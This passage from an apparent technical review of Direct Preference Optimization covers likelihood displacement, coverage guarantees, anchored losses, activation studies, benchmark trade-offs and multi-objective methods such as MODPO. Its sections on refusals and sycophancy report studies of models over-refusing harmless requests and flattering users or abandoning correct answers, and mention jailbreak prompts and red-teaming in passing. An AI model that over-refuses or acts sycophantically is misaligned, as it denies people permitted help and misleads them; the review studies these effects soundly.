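With λ at 0.1, the two possible results of the worked pair no longer tie. Their totals are 2.51 and 1.81, so training favours the one in which the preferred response became more likely. This term also stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised them further. When the researchers replaced the models' own responses with a more varied, human-labelled set, ordinary DPO caused no displacement.

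DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, so Razin and colleagues do not argue that displacement is usually harmful. The refusal experiment shows that it can be harmful when a model already behaves mostly as intended and generates both the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs.

### Later work on displacement

Training pairs can also affect one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updates on a single pair with updates on a whole data set. An update on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses similar in meaning. With many pairs, the updates for one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues had already proved that adding pairs can lower the probability of a preferred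 response, even when the added pairs express quite different preferences.

Researchers have also found displacement outside text-only models. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that repetition between video frames makes displacement worse in models that answer questions about video, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes asymmetric constraints to counter it in models that take images.

Newer proposals mostly change the method instead of discarding pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps pairs with similar responses but uses them as comparison signals about an underlying objective instead of fitting the DPO loss to them directly. That paper still describes displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods, so the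 problem seems to remain open.

### Responses that no label mentions

As discussed under over-optimisation, two policies can have the same DPO loss but assign very different probabilities to a response outside the data. In this example, the labels compare only the first two of three possible responses.

| | First | Second | Third | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
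| Policy A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 3% | 1% | 96% | 1.39 |

Both policies make the first response three times as likely as the second, so they have the same DPO loss at every β. The RLHF objective distinguishes them because it penalises drift from the reference model on the responses each policy generates. Policy B generates the third response 96% of the time and is penalised each time. With β at 1, policy B would be the best policy under RLHF only if the reward model scored the third response about 4.2 higher than the first.

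In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalised this difference as a theorem about coverage. In their analysis, the reference model also supplies the training pairs. It covers a policy with constant C if no response is more than C times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For policy B, C is 0.96/0.2 = 4.8.

Global coverage requires a single C that works for every possible policy. If it holds, and the implicit rewards have a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C√ε. Without global coverage, neither DPO nor IPO has any guarantee.

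The proof uses a reference model that generates the first two responses with probability 0.5 each and never generates the third. If β is 1 and training makes the implicit rewards of the first two too low by 0.1 each, their probabilities add up to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the remaining 10% must go to the third response. Because the reference model never generates that response, the divergence is infinite, even though the error on the training data was tiny.

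A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence cannot be infinite. But if the reference model produces a response one time in a billion, C can be as large as a billion, which makes a guarantee proportional to C useless.

RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies to policies within a set distance of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β, so policies further away do not matter. The bound on scores is realistic because developers commonly clip or rescale rewards. The guarantee can still be weak, because C may grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

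Online sampling helps here even without new labels. Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss, samples fresh responses from the current policy, and penalises divergence from the reference model on those responses. It needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO won 50.5% of its comparisons, while DPO won 44.4%. Divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. The pattern was the same with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

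HyPO still did worse than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. Unlabelled samples can reveal that the policy has drifted to the third response, but judging whether that response is good requires a label or a reward model.

Moving probability to responses outside the data can also improve the policy. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model writes each a third of the time, and the labels compare only A and B. If the policy scores responses along a single line, as in the "No" and "Never" example, it learns that each step, from A to B and from B to C, adds 1 to the reward. With β at 1, it then writes A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. B becomes less likely, although labellers preferred it to A, because probability moves to C, which is better but was not in the labelled data.

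Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and labels for only half of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was outside the data. In a second simulation the responses had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses whose rewards were random. The network extrapolates from the dispreferred response through the preferred one and beyond. In the refusal experiment, the responses beyond the preferred one were harmful answers.

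### Anchored losses

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) lets the developer choose which way the probabilities move. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a label shows which response is better, not whether either is good. If the preferred response would score 8 out of 10 and the model's usual responses score 9, making the preferred one more likely lowers quality. This is a realistic worry because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses.

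They propose two losses. With r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, these are

APO-zero: −σ(r̂_w) + σ(r̂_l)

APO-down: σ(r̂_w) − σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

APO-zero raises the preferred response and lowers the other. It suits data in which the preferred responses are better than what the model writes. APO-down lowers both, and the dispreferred one further, which suits data from weaker models. The two results of the worked pair show the effect:

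| Result | Implicit rewards | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses less likely | −0.2 and −1.2 | 0.313 | −0.219 | −0.281 |
| Preferred response more likely | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.313 | −0.245 | −0.109 |

APO-zero is lower for the second result and APO-down for the first.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four data sets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, the model wrote a response and GPT-4 Turbo improved it with as few changes as possible. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response from scratch. The third contained pairs of the model's own responses, and the fourth contained pairs from other, mostly weaker models. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, for the best of 18 checkpoints.

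| Data | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response, lightly revised | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Model's own responses, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Other models' responses, judged | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger model's response preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The argument correctly predicts the best loss in the first three rows. The size of the advantage is less certain, because choosing the best checkpoint using the test scores inflates every method's result. On a later version of the same benchmark, with different questions, APO-zero's lead over DPO on the revised responses shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9. In the last row, plain supervised training on the preferred responses did best, with a gain of 2.45.

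The revised responses seem to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs, since a lightly revised response is very similar to the original. The choice of loss may explain part of the conflict. On the first version of the benchmark, DPO gained little from these pairs, while APO-zero, which stops the preferred response's probability from falling, gained the most. Similar wording also does not guarantee a high CHES score.

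On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the implicit rewards, as APO-zero does, and later lowered them, as APO-down does. Stopping DPO early may therefore produce a policy that has moved in a different direction from one trained to the end.

Anchoring, whether through an added supervised term or through APO-zero, pulls the model toward the preferred responses even when they are worse than its own.

### What changes inside the network

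Several studies have looked for the effect of DPO in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that DPO mostly adds one fixed vector to the activations and leaves the rest of the model's internal organisation unchanged.

One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two sets of general conversations, one of them Anthropic's. For each held-out prompt, it measured how training had shifted the final hidden vector, then used cosine similarity to compare the direction of that shift with the average shift over all prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most values were in the high 0.9s.

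They also changed the hidden vectors directly. Shifting the original model's vectors in the preferred direction improved its ratings and reduced toxic language up to a point, after which its answers drifted from what the prompt asked. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model nearly restored the original behaviour. This second result adds little to the cosine measurements, because if every prompt's shift is almost the same vector, subtracting that vector must return the activations close to their original values.

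Raina and colleagues support the claim with the formula above, where the gap between two tokens is h · (u_w − u_l). Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, object that the formula does not imply a common direction. The vector u_w − u_l for "No" over "Never" differs from the one for "Sure" over "Yes", so the shifts share a direction only if the data cause them to. For longer responses, the formula is also exact only at the first token where the two responses differ.

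Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small add-on matrices in a model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The training pairs covered many different concepts for responses to express. The resulting shifts depended on context, and how closely they matched a standard fixed direction for each concept varied between concepts. A poor match rules out only that particular direction, as the researchers acknowledge, and training on many concepts at once differs from training on general conversations, as Raina and colleagues did. One direction may be too little for a data set that rewards different things on different prompts, even if it is enough for one that rewards much the same style throughout.

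Researchers also disagree about how many neurons are involved when DPO makes a model less toxic. Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO works by reducing the activations of a few "toxic neurons", which push the output toward offensive words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained each model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then set chosen neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

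The rest of the effect came from small changes across the network. Just over half of all neurons moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it toward toxicity, for a net reduction. In every model, four groups of neurons together reproduced at least most of DPO's effect. Some of the neurons in these groups push against toxic language, and DPO made them more active.

This result contradicts the idea of a few responsible neurons, but it is compatible with a shift in one direction, because many small changes can add up to a single vector. Yang and colleagues' data allow a rough test of that. They trained a classifier to find the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic text, and subtracted it from the original models' activations:

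| Model | Toxicity before | After subtracting one direction | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

One direction therefore accounts for half or more of the reduction in toxicity. Subtracting more of it lowers toxicity further but makes the text less fluent, so these shares depend on how much fluency one is willing to lose. They were also measured on a single narrow behaviour, for which one direction should work unusually well.

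The studies also disagree about how much DPO disturbs the weights. Yang and colleagues found that the vectors through which individual neurons affect the output had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original values after DPO. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO disrupts the arrangement of neurons, and proposes training that rotates the weights to preserve it. Its evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can distort distances, so Yang and colleagues' direct measurement is more convincing. The rotation method did limit the fall in the probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses, while ranking pairs about as accurately as DPO.

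## Measured trade-offs between objectives after ordinary DPO training

Guo and colleagues used several methods to train the same model on the same data, and scored each result on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. DPO made the model much safer and somewhat less helpful. Larger training reports from 2025 and 2026 more often show DPO improving many skills at once, partly because their developers choose pairs in which the objectives rarely conflict.

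### One data set, four training methods

Guo and colleagues trained models from Mistral-7B on Anthropic's conversations, UltraFeedback (which has GPT-4's scores for helpfulness and honesty), and a new set of 3,000 harmful instructions. Each instruction came with a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4 then scored the trained models out of 10 on MT-Bench for helpfulness, HaluEval 2.0 for honesty (specifically, invented facts), and 200 adversarial prompts for harmlessness.

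| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 |

DPO nearly doubled the harmlessness score and lowered helpfulness by 0.54. Honesty also fell, but by too little to mean much, since the score is an average over five subjects and DPO's score fell by 0.78 in education but rose by 0.56 in biomedicine. PPO may have kept its helpfulness only because that training run barely changed any of the scores.

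The last row suggests that most of the lost helpfulness was avoidable. Curry-DPO trains on one objective per round. With the same data, it came within 0.12 points of ordinary DPO on harmlessness and scored 0.91 points higher on helpfulness, so ordinary DPO had probably stopped well short of the Pareto front.

These results are for one 7-billion-parameter model and one mix of data. GPT-4 judged the tests and also wrote many of the training scores, so a model could do well by learning to produce what GPT-4 scores highly. Human annotators gave scores at least 91% similar to GPT-4's, but they checked outputs from Guo and colleagues' own method, not from DPO.

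In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues found that the trade-off DPO made between qualities depended on the test questions. They compared a model trained with DPO on mixed data against one trained only on the highest-rated data. On MT-Bench questions, the DPO model was more harmless (7.28 against 6.89) but less helpful and less honest. On HaluEval questions, it was more helpful but less honest and less harmless.

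Relying on a model as judge is a weakness here. *AD4EDU* (2026) tested DPO on models that write audio descriptions of university lectures. A model judge using a scoring rubric gave the DPO model 6.32 and the fine-tuned model it started from 5.37. The DPO model did not rank first on any other measure in the study, and there was no clear winner when the two were compared directly.

### Before and after DPO in open training reports

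A few developers publish scores for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) does so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models write out long reasoning first. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 or more prompts, then reinforcement learning. Here are some of the scores before and after DPO:

| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B |
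|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 → 37.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 | 45.8 → 48.6 | 55.7 → 57.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
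| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 65.8 → 67.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

Across all the tests in the report, DPO raised 61 of 74 scores. This is strong evidence that a gain on one objective does not have to come with a loss on another. But both Think models got worse at following precise instructions, such as a length limit, on IFEval and a second test. The larger Instruct model lost 3.2 points on safety while gaining 27.5 points on chat.

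*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open Swiss models whose developers ran DPO after reinforcement learning. They used online DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model and offline DPO followed by online DPO for the 70-billion-parameter one. The average over 37 benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. Mathematics, tool use, chat and safety all improved in both models.

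Here too, some scores fell while others improved. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, the larger model fell from 75.2% to 66.7%, although the smaller one improved. Both models lost about three points on HumanEval, a coding test.

Benchmark averages can also miss losses that nobody thought to measure. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) independently tested the Apertus models. DPO raised the smaller model's score for following the developers' published charter from 34 to 57, the largest gain of any training stage. It also made that model worse on two of the study's adversarial tests, and made the 70-billion-parameter model worse on one of them. This may be partly because the judge that labelled the online pairs scored only helpfulness.

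### Refusals and over-refusals

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, often because the request resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal is the most obvious conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since the simplest way to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more of all requests.

*Apertus 1.5* reports that refusals of such harmless prompts rose sharply during the alignment stages at both model sizes. DPO was the only method used in those stages for the released 70-billion-parameter model, so it must account for that model's rise in refusals. The model's safety scores also improved, so this is a trade-off of the kind Guo and colleagues describe.

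DPO can also reduce refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. Averaged over three runs, DPO cut refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 15.5 points on one test and 1.6 on another. In a second set of models, whose pretraining included safety material near the end, refusals fell by 6.8 points overall. Users of a chat site mostly vote for useful answers, so training on their votes does little to reinforce refusals.

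Both results suggest that the preference pairs matter more than the training method. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), instruction tuning that made models safer also made them over-refuse, so the trade-off appeared without DPO. The researchers then built DPO pairs meant to improve the trade-off, in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred over a refusal. The model can learn from these pairs when refusing is wrong, which it cannot learn from harmful prompts alone.

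Over-refusal is hard to remove after DPO without other losses. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an over-refusal rate of 69.2% after safety training with DPO. Further fine-tuning on harmless data reduced this to 32.4%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 62.5% to 36.5%. The model was very small, and these figures do not include its over-refusal rate before DPO.

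### Truthfulness and sycophancy

DPO raised all four Olmo models' scores on PopQA, a test of little-known facts, by about four or five points. PopQA is scored by recall, so longer answers may have helped. On more general tests, the effect can be close to zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to update models' factual knowledge and then checked six general benchmarks, including one for truthfulness. The average rose by 0.2 points for a Qwen3 model and fell by 2.1 for a Gemma 4 model.

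Honesty also includes telling people things they don't want to hear. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because labellers may prefer responses that match their own views. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three model families with published checkpoints: Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers when challenged, how often it echoed a user's opinions, and how often its advice flattered the user.

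After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models gave sycophantic responses in 51% to 92% of cases, depending on the test. Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

This result does not rule out DPO as a cause of sycophancy. All four increases occurred among the six comparisons that involved DPO, while SmolLM3, which used the anchored method APO instead, showed no increase on any test. But the effects of DPO were mixed. It made Tülu 3 echo opinions more often (84.8% to 92.0%) but abandon correct answers less often (50.9% to 45.1%). The later reinforcement learning stage made Olmo 3 echo opinions more often by 11.7 percentage points, a larger increase than DPO produced in any comparison.

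Some of the sycophancy that DPO adds may come from the models that write the training responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that these models can pass on their own sycophancy through response pairs that look neutral. The paper recommends taking both responses in a pair from models with about the same level of sycophancy. Its evidence covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual quiz.

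### Calibration, diversity and reasoning

A well-calibrated model is confident when it is likely to be right and doubtful when it isn't. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) tested how well a model could find errors in its own solutions before and after DPO. The original model flagged 67.8% of its errors, while a version trained on forward reasoning flagged 44.7% and one trained on backward checking flagged 46.3%. The paper suggests that learning to prefer answers marked as correct may raise a model's confidence in general. The trained models were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

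Some losses that appear after training come from stages other than preference training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training made their answers less sensitive to the difference on average, even though their internal activations still contained the information. In the two models with published checkpoints for each stage, the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. A researcher comparing only the base and final models could easily have attributed it to DPO.

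Preference training can also make a model's responses more alike. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes how training that favours a narrow set of responses concentrates probability on them, which reduces variety and creativity. This clearly harms creative writing, but for problems with a right answer it matters only if the model can no longer find a solution in several attempts.

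Results differ on whether DPO helps a model solve more problems when it has several attempts. In *Olmo 3*, the DPO model's outputs were less varied than the fine-tuned model's, yet it was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. DPO had apparently removed mostly unhelpful variation. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write formal proofs that a computer can check, found almost no new ability. At 4 billion parameters, the fine-tuned and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the fine-tuned model another 8. DPO mainly improved reliability, raising the share of outputs verified as correct by 4.6 percentage points in the largest model.

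Neither study found that DPO shrank the range of problems a model could solve. But both used preference pairs chosen to reward good reasoning, and pairs chosen for a pleasant tone could have a different effect.

### Telling the causes apart

A quality can fall after DPO because the preference pairs favoured another quality at its expense, because the data covered it too little, or because the loss degraded it as a side effect. Few studies isolate any of these causes, but the open reports contain some useful comparisons.

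The developers of Olmo and Apertus chose preference pairs that avoid most conflicts between objectives. For the Olmo Think models, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion wrote the dispreferred ones. The larger model scored higher on all ten benchmarks that the report lists for both, averaging 83.2 against 35.1, so the preferred response was usually better in most ways. For offline training, the Apertus developers scored each response on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, then paired the responses that had the highest and lowest averages. The four scores were so closely correlated that the developers used only helpfulness in the online stage.

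The broad gains in these reports therefore show that DPO can improve many qualities together when the same response is better on nearly all of them, but they are little evidence of how it handles conflicting pairs. Such agreement is less likely in Guo and colleagues' mix of jailbreak prompts and ordinary questions, and DPO produced a clear trade-off there. None of these studies isolated the effect of conflicting pairs by training the same model with and without them.

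The evidence for an unbalanced data mix is better. While developing Olmo 3 Instruct, the researchers ran DPO on different kinds of pairs from the same 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Strong model against weak model | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Best against worst, judged by GPT | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
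| Both kinds of pair | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Training with only the first kind of pair raised the mathematics score by 13.6 points and lowered the instruction-following score by 4.6. Adding the second kind of pair removed almost all of that loss and improved mathematics slightly further, which suggests that the apparent trade-off did not come from a fixed conflict between the two skills.

The amount of data can also create a trade-off. Scores on chat and logic puzzles levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while mathematics scores were still improving. Any amount of data a developer chooses for a single model therefore favours some skills over others. Adding more pairs about a subject does not reliably improve it, since extra coding prompts lowered the coding scores.

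The Olmo researchers also continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the Think data, which helps separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the responses. Instruction following fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with fine-tuning and to 75.2 with DPO. Since the drops were nearly the same, they probably came from the preferred responses rather than from DPO's push against the dispreferred ones. However, fine-tuning lowered the average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO raised it to 72.9.

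Other declines in performance do appear to come from the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, refusals fell even though the labels never preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs, or passes through the data, and then dropped sharply for every base model tested. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not select the best version. Olmo and Apertus were trained for a single epoch, so they may have avoided some of this decline.

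### DPO beside reinforcement learning

At the end of 2026, developers mostly use DPO as one of several training stages. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. This account is based on open models because the companies that make the strongest closed models rarely publish scores for each stage.

The order of the training stages varies. The Olmo developers put DPO before reinforcement learning after comparing the options on their 7-billion-parameter Think model. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run. On skills that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as chat, the model trained with DPO still scored higher than the one without it.

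The Apertus developers ran DPO after reinforcement learning. The released 70-billion-parameter model ends with DPO, but the smaller one went through a short final stage, in which it learned from a judge's written feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. Reinforcement learning had cut the 70-billion-parameter model's average response from 367 tokens to 253, and the preference stage raised it to 495. Online DPO alone made this model's answers short and brittle, so the developers ran offline DPO first. At 8 billion parameters they compared the methods directly on instruction following:

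| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO roughly matched reinforcement learning, although it relied only on a judge's ratings and no program checked whether answers met the instructions. Offline DPO, which trained on responses from 24 other models, gained much less. Online DPO's advantage may come from training on the model's own responses, from using a different judge, or from both.

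Some developers use DPO without a reinforcement learning stage. *Olmo 3* notes that SmolLM had preference training but no reinforcement learning. DPO is also still commonly used for qualities that are easier to recognise than to specify. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The developers prompted their own model to write the preferred refusals to unsafe requests instead of using refusals written by people.

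A later reinforcement learning stage also involves trade-offs. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that this stage improved the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics and instruction following but lowered its average safety score from 87.2 to 85.5. The larger Olmo 3 Instruct model gained 34.6 points in competition mathematics at this stage but lost 9.9 points on chat. A developer who replaced DPO with reinforcement learning would therefore still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

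## Weighting several objectives inside the loss

When a developer has separate labels for each objective, the simplest way to aim DPO at a chosen balance is to compute one DPO loss per objective and minimise their weighted sum:

w₁ L₁ + w₂ L₂ + …

Loss weighting minimises the weighted sum w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where L₁ is the average DPO loss on the pairs with labels for the first objective, L₂ is the average for the second, and so on. This averages labels in the way described earlier. If a pair has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, multiplying the loss on its helpfulness labels by 0.3 has the same effect as making them 30% of all its labels. In the earlier example, response A leads B by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore give A a best margin of −0.07, whereas the weighted average of the two margins is 0.5.

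Changing the weights cannot always fix this. Suppose that on a second prompt A leads by only 0.4 on helpfulness and trails by 0.1 on harmlessness. Both differences are a tenth of their size on the first prompt, so any weighted sum of rewards favours the same side on both prompts. But loss weighting favours B on the first prompt and A on the second, by 0.05. No weighted sum of rewards makes the resulting policy the best one, and another policy could earn the same average rewards while staying closer to the reference model. Loss weighting can therefore land on the wrong part of the Pareto front or miss the front entirely.

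Most pairs have only one label per objective, so the loss does not depend on how much the two responses differ on each objective. If the two labels conflict, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(w₁/w₂) in favour of the first objective's choice. This margin is 1.39 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and zero for equal weights. If the labels agree, training widens the margin without limit.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested loss weighting on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries with human labels for quality. They added a second label that always preferred the shorter summary, and the two labels conflicted in 60% of the pairs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, loss weighting generally improved the heavier objective at the expense of the lighter one, whichever objective had the larger weight. Some of this trade-off was unavoidable because of how they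 scored the objectives. Each score was the average of σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) over held-out pairs, and on a conflicting pair the values for the two objectives always add up to one. Both averages can therefore rise together only through pairs on which the labels agree.

If the objectives' data sets have no prompts in common, a flexible enough policy could in theory fit each data set separately, and any positive weights would give the same result. In practice the weights still have an effect, because the losses compete for shared parameters and a limited number of training steps.

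### Merging models

Another approach is to train one model per objective and average their parameters. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced this in 2023 as "rewarded soups", using reinforcement learning to train the separate models. DPO soups use DPO instead. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two trained models, the merged model has parameters

θ = w₁ θ₁ + w₂ θ₂

Each model trains on one objective's labels, so labels are not averaged across objectives. If margins changed in proportion to parameters, merging models with margins of 4 and −1 for A would give the correct 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, so the merged margin is an approximation, which should get worse as the two models move further from their common starting point.

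Rewarded soups are attractive because they take less compute. With weights in steps of 0.1, a soup needs two trained models instead of 11 for two objectives, and four instead of 286 for four. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared rewarded soups with multi-objective RLHF, which trains a new policy on the weighted sum of rewards for each set of weights. Training five policies from Llama-2 7B with multi-objective RLHF took 1,477 GPU-hours, and training the two for the soup took 623. Each policy took about 300 GPU-hours with either method, so the saving came entirely from training fewer policies.

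The soups needed less computation than multi-objective RLHF but consistently did worse in tests that traded helpfulness against harmlessness and against humour. Gupta and colleagues found a similar weakness in soups of models trained with online DPO. These soups scored highest on each single objective, but one model trained on many different weights gave better combinations in between. They suggest this is because each model in a soup does badly on the objective it wasn't trained for. They also note that soups take a lot of computation to run, because the parameters must be merged again for every user's weights.

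### MODPO

Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains on one objective's labels and corrects the loss for the others. The derivation follows DPO's, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward. For two objectives, the best policy π* satisfies

w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Labels for the first objective depend only on r₁, so the next step is to solve for it:

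r₁(x, y) = (β/w₁) log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − (w₂/w₁) r₂(x, y) + (β/w₁) log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) cancels within a pair, as in DPO. Replacing π* with the policy in training, and r₂ with the scores of a reward model, gives the MODPO loss for a pair labelled on the first objective:

−log σ( margin/w₁ − (w₂/w₁) (r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l)) )

The margin already contains β, so dividing the margin by w₁ is the same as running DPO with β/w₁ in place of β. With more than two objectives, the correction adds up the weighted reward differences for all the others. Zhou and colleagues turned a DPO implementation into a MODPO one with two extra lines of code.

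Suppose a developer applies this to A and B, using the helpfulness labels. A wins 98.2% of them, so the expression inside σ should equal 4. The helpfulness weight is 0.3, and A is worse by 1 on harmlessness, which has a weight of 0.7. Writing m for the margin in favour of A,

m/0.3 + 0.7/0.3 = 4, so m = 0.5

This is the margin given by the weighted sum of rewards. Scaling alone would give 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, the contribution from helpfulness, and the correction then subtracts 0.7 for harmlessness. Training on the harmlessness labels and correcting for helpfulness gives the same margin, because (m − 1.2)/0.7 = −1 also has the solution m = 0.5.

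The exact result depends on having enough labels to show that A wins 98.2% of the time. With a single label for A, MODPO widens the margin without limit, as DPO does, but the correction changes the gradient weight of each pair. DPO starts every pair at a gradient weight of 0.5. With these objective weights, MODPO starts a pair at 0.09 if its preferred response is worse by 1 on harmlessness, and at 0.91 if it is better by 1. Early training therefore concentrates on pairs where the more helpful response is also the safer one.

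Here is how the methods compare on the example, and what they cost for two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1:

| Method | Margin for A at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Models to train for all 11 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | −0.07 | 11 policies |
| DPO soups | 0.5 if merging were exactly linear | 2 policies |
| MODPO | 0.5 | 11 policies, one of which can supply the rewards |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 0.5 | 11 policies and 2 reward models |

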